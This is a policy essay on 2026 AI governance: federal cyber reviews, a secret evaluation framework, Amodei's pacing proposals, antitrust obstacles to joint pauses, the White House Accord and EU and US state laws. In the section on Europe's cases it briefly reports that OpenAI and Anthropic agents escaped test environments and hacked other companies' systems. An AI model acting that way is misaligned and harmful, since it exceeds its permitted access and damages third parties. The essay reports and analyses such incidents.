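A careful company loses ground when it waits and its competitors don't. A shared standard is meant to remove that disadvantage by making them all wait. In the earlier 30-day example, the developer's lead in released models fell from six months to five because its rival released its models without waiting. If the rival also has to wait 30 days, the lead stays at six months, though customers get each model a month later.

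For this to work, a standard needs four things.

- It has to cover every competitor that could overtake a careful company.
- It has to use a common test, or companies will choose easy ones.
- Companies need proof that the others are complying.
- Breaking the rules has to cost a company more than it gains.

The standard's coverage matters most when a competitor outside it is close behind. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that has accepted the 30-day wait and two months ahead of one that hasn't. The wait reduces the two-month lead to about one month but doesn't affect the six-month lead.

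A higher chance of detection can partly make up for a smaller penalty, and vice versa. Suppose a company would earn an extra $300 million by skipping the wait. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty must exceed $1.2 billion to deter it. If the chance is three in four, anything over $400 million is enough. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers, or lost access to government contracts.

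### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the US government's main attempt at a common review, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' advanced cyber abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides which models are above the threshold, termed "covered frontier models" in the order.

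Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. A company that already planned to spend several weeks with trusted partners would therefore have to add the government's month before those weeks. It could recover much of that time by running its own final tests and repairs during the month, and officials could finish early, since 30 days is a maximum.

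The benchmarks measure only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, so the government would have to identify that risk through CAISI's separate testing agreements.

Even this limited review met resistance. Trump had planned to sign an order on May 21 but called it off, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The decision reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

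Accounts differ on how much the order changed. Mitchell describes the abandoned version as broader, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. The signed order explicitly rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence. The fear of losing the lead therefore delayed a voluntary review by 12 days and may have weakened it, before anyone had measured how the review would affect developers.

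### The framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline and discussed it with companies at the White House three days later. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers.

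Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it applies to state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

How officials define the first of these terms could determine whether the framework treats competitors equally. If they use a fixed level of hacking ability, every developer of a closed model has to wait when its model reaches that level. If "state of the art" means close to the best model of the day, the leader has to wait, but a follower that reaches the same ability six months later doesn't. The review would then shorten the leader's public lead by up to a month, which is the problem a shared standard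 is supposed to solve.

Officials also reportedly told companies to submit models that were as close to launch-ready as possible. Zuckerberg had proposed giving the government unfinished checkpoints instead. Testing a nearly finished model gives more reliable results, because further training can change a checkpoint. But a review that starts so late is harder to run alongside other work.

During the review, submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to an Axios report that Nolan quotes. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model. If so, the framework could delay development as well as release. In the earlier example of a model that makes research 20% faster, the developer lost six days of progress by going 30 days without it. The restriction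 would also reduce the dangers METR warned about, such as theft or sabotage before release, so it may be justified for some models. But a government worried about the American lead should know that this restriction would probably slow developers more than any other part of its review.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Some people think this helps companies catch up by giving them fewer obligations. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models because they look government-approved. Both effects are plausible, depending on who a developer's customers are. A start-up selling to hobbyists gains from a quick release, while one selling to banks may lose contracts. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

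In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from its preview, although Forlini's sources did see some smaller companies at the August meeting. A small company that hasn't seen the rules can't tell whether its next model will need a review, so it can't build one into its schedule as a large company that has read them can.

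There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. That reason doesn't apply to the definitions, the time limits or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Companies are also less likely to accept a shared delay if they can't check that their competitors face the same one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The federation accepts that another assessor would take more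 time, but thinks the delay would be manageable. That seems right only if the assessor works within the 30 days, rather than starting afterwards.

### Is the review a licence in practice?

Critics of the framework say companies can't refuse it in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes how much institutional machinery it creates.

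The critics' best evidence comes from the weeks before the framework existed. In June, the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. OpenAI then delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found that the model had abilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July.

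Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had also begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

The official is right about the law, as far as the order goes. But a company that refuses a review knows that the government has already removed a competitor's model from sale. For developers of the strongest cyber models, the arrangement is probably closer to a licence than a request, but it lacks some of the protections a licence normally offers, such as published criteria and a way to appeal.

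That threat gives the framework a penalty for defecting that the order doesn't mention. But it is a poor way to enforce a shared standard because nobody can predict when officials will use it. A company on bad terms with the government, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon, has reason to doubt that officials would treat it the same as its competitors. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argues that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

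### The employees' statement and Amodei's three steps

People inside the companies wanted something broader than a month of cyber tests. Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on July 28. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signers were particularly worried that AI systems would start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them.

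The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Others went further. Axios reports that Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but weaker evidence that they agree on what to do.

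Amodei was more specific in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
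3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models and to let outsiders confirm the work. He does not want training to stop. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

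Amodei also says that coordination would let developers gain this time without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Developers would keep their commercial advantage if all their close competitors took part, but preserving the American lead is much harder. Recent estimates of that lead over individual Chinese models range from two to eight months, all less than a year. If a one-year American slowdown also delayed Chinese developers by six months, the lead would still shrink by six months. So the second step could provide a few months by itself, but a year or two would probably require Chinese restraint as well.

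Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the proposal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

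Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the first step, but the companies have not announced a common limit on the rate of progress, which was the most ambitious part of the second step.

### Can companies police themselves?

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company all year, would mainly verify whether it runs the tests it promised, including tests on models it never releases to the public. They would also already know something about a model when it is finished, which should shorten the final review. This kind of oversight may therefore take less of a developer's time than a few weeks of outside testing before each release.

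Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that they are backed by the threat of heavy fines. Without a mandate or penalties, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

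Karpf also worries about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator who earns as much as Anthropic's staff will probably depend on money from people invested in the company. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

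The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives this concern some support because OpenAI could remove details from the report. But the investigators contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, so an outsider without legal power can still find useful information. An evaluator the company can dismiss is much less useful for stopping a dangerous project.

Some of the problems are fixable. A government or a common fund could pay the evaluators, and a contract could stop the company from dismissing them or blocking their reports. Evaluators could also agree not to work for a company for a year or two after assessing it, though they would probably want more money in return.

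Karpf's broader objection is that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what he wants governments to require of others. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. That is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules, but a requirement can suit one company and still protect the public. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

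OpenAI partly agrees with the objection, at least in its published position. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* holds that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single company should decide the pace of AI. So the companies have been asking for government oversight, and the administration has mostly told them to proceed without it.

### What competition law allows

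The companies can't simply agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks a lot like one.

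In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies this to an evaluation-based scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to the scheme.

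| Arrangement | Risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failure still holds back another's products |
| The companies agree with each other to pause | High, because a court may treat it as an agreement to limit output |
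| A law requires every company to pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other of failures, verify compliance and punish cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Two of them, verification and punishment, are among the four things a shared standard needs.

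Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government won't.

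That worry became less theoretical on September 18, 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, harming paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies on the executives' own statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

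The suit could easily fail, because executives can publicly support slowing down without agreeing with each other to do it, and the companies may have worked together on test methods or security instead. It may still discourage cooperation, since executives now know that a plaintiff can use their calls for caution against them.

There are earlier signs of this effect. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics links that limit to concerns about competition law, though both companies also had commercial reasons to keep unfinished products secret. The center adds that companies sharing information about distillation were unsure how much the law allowed.

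Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to testing itself. Companies can use the same benchmark, publish how they test and let the same outside body examine their models without agreeing on when to release them. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The legal trouble starts when they promise each other to wait, even though that is the promise that would equalise the delay.

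Several changes could make it lawful, or at least legally safer, for companies to pause together. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance could explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. It wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so some legal risk would remain. Companies can also ask either agency to review a particular plan, but Just Security warns that this often takes months, which is too slow when a dangerous model is nearly finished.

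A professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, could also forbid its members from building unsafe AI. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that courts might judge such a standard by the rule of reason if it corrected a market failure and did not directly affect prices or output, but does not claim that the standard would survive. It would be legally risky, since the Supreme Court has ruled against a professional association of engineers, and a rule against building certain models could directly affect output.

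AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption.

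The two requests are more compatible than Ferguson suggests. If Congress required everyone to wait, companies would hardly need an exemption, but until it does, an agreement is the only way they can share the delay. But his suspicion of a broad exemption is fair, because four large companies that could lawfully agree to slow down could also cut research spending, keep prices high and claim safety as the reason. Felstead opposes a general exemption for the same reason and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions. For example, it could cover only pauses that follow a failed test and require an agency to approve each one.

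### The White House Accord

The agreement the companies did sign avoids this legal problem by setting no pace. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of control and audit that each company should have.

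1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

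This is broader than the June order because it covers biological risks and the training of models that may never go on sale. It has no deadline, no required test and no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The table compares the accord with the government's framework and with embedded evaluators.

| What a shared standard needs | Unpublished framework | Embedded evaluators | White House Accord |
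|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Leading closed models whose developers volunteer | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own choice | Six companies, none of them Chinese |
| A common test | Classified cyber benchmarks | None; evaluators check each company's own commitments | None; each company designs its own controls |
| Proof of compliance | Officials examine the model | Outsiders see models and how the company trains them | Auditors report to the company's board |
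| A cost for defecting | None stated, though officials have used export controls | A critical report, if the evaluator can publish it | None stated |

The wording of the third layer is a particular weakness. Auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so a company can pass with controls intended to do very little. Suppose one company's filter is meant to stop 90% of dangerous requests and another's is meant to stop 50%, and both work as designed. The second company gets as good an audit as the first, even though its filter lets through five times as many dangerous requests.

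The accord could still reduce the disadvantage of being careful. A company that had no outside auditor now has to pay for one or break a promise that its chief executive made beside the president. Zuckerberg's signature matters because he had resisted coordinated slowdowns and Meta had been slow to sign a testing agreement. But he gave up little, since the accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, which was already his position, and doesn't require anyone to delay a release.

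Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Who is right depends partly on a less prominent clause, in which the companies agreed to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to choose common tests and a minimum level for safeguards. Publishing the auditors' findings would also help, because customers could then leave a company that did badly, and no company would have to promise a competitor that it would wait.

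## Mandatory evaluation and whom it can reach

The White House Accord binds only the companies that chose to sign it. A law can bind the others too, with fines for those that skip required tests, so a careful developer should no longer fall behind by testing. But this works only against competitors the law can reach. The law also has to require testing, and most existing rules on frontier models only require companies to disclose what they have done.

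### What companies must do before a release

Apart from China's pre-launch reviews, which mostly concern the content a model may produce, the main laws on frontier models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to decide who has the fullest duties, and the American laws add a revenue threshold.

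| Law | Who has the fullest duties | What they must do before release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, and a report on the model that summarises risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
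| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only the EU law requires testing outright. This duty took effect in August 2025. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but they don't need approval before a release. The European Commission can test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it, but it could not use these powers until August 2, 2026.

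The Act leaves the method of testing fairly open. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the details for four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company that signs it must normally use outside evaluators and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by about the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, but a company that doesn't follow the code must show compliance another way.

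SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it doesn't prescribe any test. A company that has promised to test for biological risks therefore breaks the law if it skips those tests. The weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could presumably use its clause about careless competitors without breaking this law.

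New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to drop that ban and bring the text close to California's. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days.

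The fines differ even more than the duties. In the earlier example, deterring a company from skipping a 30-day wait required a penalty above $1.2 billion. The European maximum reaches that level for a company with turnover above $40 billion, while a California court would have to find more than a thousand violations to impose that much.

There is no good official estimate of what these laws cost a frontier developer. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a typical "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €170,000, and that complying with the planned Act would add €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these additions come to 5% to 9% of the system's cost. The estimate doesn't cover the rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later, and a percentage for a small product can't be applied to a model that costs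 billions. The Future Society, a non-profit that favours AI regulation, estimated in 2023 that the duties then under negotiation would cost about 1% or less of the investment in a large model.

Neither estimate includes the cost of a late release. None of the three laws has a waiting period, so any delay comes from the tests and repairs. The leading companies already do most of this work, so the added burden should fall mainly on companies that have been skipping it. That would make competition somewhat more even, although the laws don't delay every company equally.

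### Europe's first cases

The Commission started using its new powers within months. The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

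Their best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this covers the escaped tests. In the Hugging Face case, the argument is strongest for the internal prototype that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI never meant to release it. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month but accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an attack on another company's servers did happen in the real world. But lawmakers were thinking of deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so this exclusion may not help the Commission much.

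If the lawyers are right, the EU can punish a developer for failing to test a model it sells, but not for testing one so carelessly that the model breaks into someone else's computers. Ordinary laws on hacking and negligence might still apply.

It also matters which companies the Commission investigates. OpenAI and Anthropic test extensively and disclosed their incidents, while a company that tested less would have had fewer incidents to report. If the Commission investigates only companies that report on themselves, it will add to the burden of being careful. It could avoid this by also testing models whose developers have published little or nothing.

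### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

On September 29, 2026, the day the White House Accord was signed, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a mandatory review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Such a request fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

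The bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

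The voluntary federal framework allows up to 30 days for review, so a 45-day minimum is much stricter. As with the voluntary review, the delay would depend on how finished the model has to be when review begins. If the board wanted the final version, the company could lose a month and a half of its public lead over any competitor not covered by the law.

Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily.

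Cruz's complaint about haste was fair, because the bill didn't yet have a number and Warner wanted to pass it without a recorded vote. The patchwork of state laws is a weaker reason to oppose frontier rules in particular, since New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Cruz evidently doesn't think the race with China rules out regulation, because he said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

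Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed to incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed. On the same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for mandatory testing before deployment, arguing in The Washington Post that national security was at stake.

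Two weeks earlier, senators had been negotiating an arguably tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. By the morning of Cruz's objection, those talks had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

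The fight over state law has lasted longer than the fight over testing. In 2025 Cruz tried to ban state AI regulation through a budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order to discourage state AI laws. Senator Brian Schatz's office announced the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill by six senators to repeal the order.

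In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in a 269-page draft. It would require the top developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

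Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For frontier testing alone, the trade looks better than she suggests, because audits go further than anything California or New York requires. But for three years, a very long time in AI, the ceiling would also stop states from responding if the federal rules proved too weak.

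In July Obernolte introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Like the draft, it relies on audits and disclosure. Neither the House bill nor Warner's had become law by the time Congress left for the election. Warner promised to keep pushing, and Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue in the session after the election. In October, Democrats in both chambers put forward more plans, including a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

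### Amodei's proposals for testing and blocking models

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois because Dario Amodei thought the dangers were still too unclear in 2023 and 2024 to write good tests into law. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this had changed. Mythos Preview's hacking ability had persuaded him that it was time for binding rules, with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the model.

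Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit that power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. These are sensible precautions, given that officials had just begun deciding company by company who could use the newest models. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

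The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The aviation comparison is less reassuring here than Amodei suggests. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Private testers of AI would need protection from the companies that pay them, or developers would tend to choose the most lenient tester.

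An AI agency could also be too slow. In the same essay, Amodei complains that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory system, and he wants regulators to move faster. A frontier model is out of date within months, so an AI agency that took nearly as long would in effect ban new models. For his proposal to work, the agency would have to meet deadlines as well as have powers.

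In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep the industry from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems with little human involvement. The last principle is the pacing he had called for in September.

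The speed limit and the pacing would probably reduce a developer's lead more than tests, audits and resident evaluators would, because they slow development by design. Any competitor not covered by the law could use that time to catch up. Amodei responds that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, mainly by restricting its access to chips.

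Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he would not let a company escape liability by showing that it had complied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, and on China. He would let federal law override the states on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier safety.

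Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the reasoning behind the principles. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, but Mowshowitz objects that he gives no argument for this. Mowshowitz thinks good engineering and moderate caution handle most of the problems with current systems, but that the best practices Anthropic offers as an example to the industry are "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a law that made every company copy Anthropic would hold them all to a standard that is too low. Amodei partly allows for this. In June he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and could then need much stricter rules.

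### Four cases

A government has four main ways to make someone test a model or to limit the use of an untested one. It can control access to its market, regulate the companies that host models, set conditions for its own purchases, and restrict advanced chips. How well these measures work depends on whom the government is trying to reach.

| Who the government wants to reach | Market access | Hosting | Procurement | Chips |
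|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign company selling in the market | Yes | If it uses local servers | Yes | Slows its later models |
| Foreign open-weight model on local computers | Only products built on it | Public libraries and cloud services, not private machines | Government users and suppliers | Slows later models only |
| Criminal group with a downloaded copy | No | Only if it rents computers | No | No |

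A US laboratory can't avoid a federal mandate without leaving the country, and even then it would probably want American customers. All four levers and the courts can reach it. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for US laboratories. A law could make Meta and xAI, which got poor grades in the 2025 safety index, run the same tests as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The cautious companies would then have much less reason to fear that a reckless American competitor would outgrow them by testing less.

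A foreign company that sells in the market is harder to reach. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and developers from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. Fines may be difficult to collect from a company with no European assets, but cutting off its sales is easier. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order concerned privacy, but a regulator could do the same to a company that refused to test.

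Such a company's models may fall below the thresholds anyway. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model behind R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The newest Chinese models are larger, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Still, compute thresholds favour companies that build capable models with less compute, which Chinese developers have had to become good at doing.

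American legislators could also base the duty on the sale instead of the developer's nationality. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, an earlier Warner bill would require companies to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce, with fines of at least $100,000 a day. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to give unreleased weights to an American intelligence agency, and Beijing would be very unlikely to allow it. The company would more likely stop selling to Americans and publish the weights for anyone to download, which would leave the government with less control than before.

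Once the weights are public, the developer's cooperation matters much less. Italians could still download DeepSeek's models after the app became unavailable. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service nine days after the model's release, so an American customer could use it without dealing with DeepSeek.

A government could require cloud companies and public model libraries to carry only models that have passed certain tests. This would be useful for reaching business users, who mostly want a reliable service from a company they can sue. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from where its model may be used, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. Regulators can then hold that company responsible, though a small software company may not know how to evaluate a model it didn't train.

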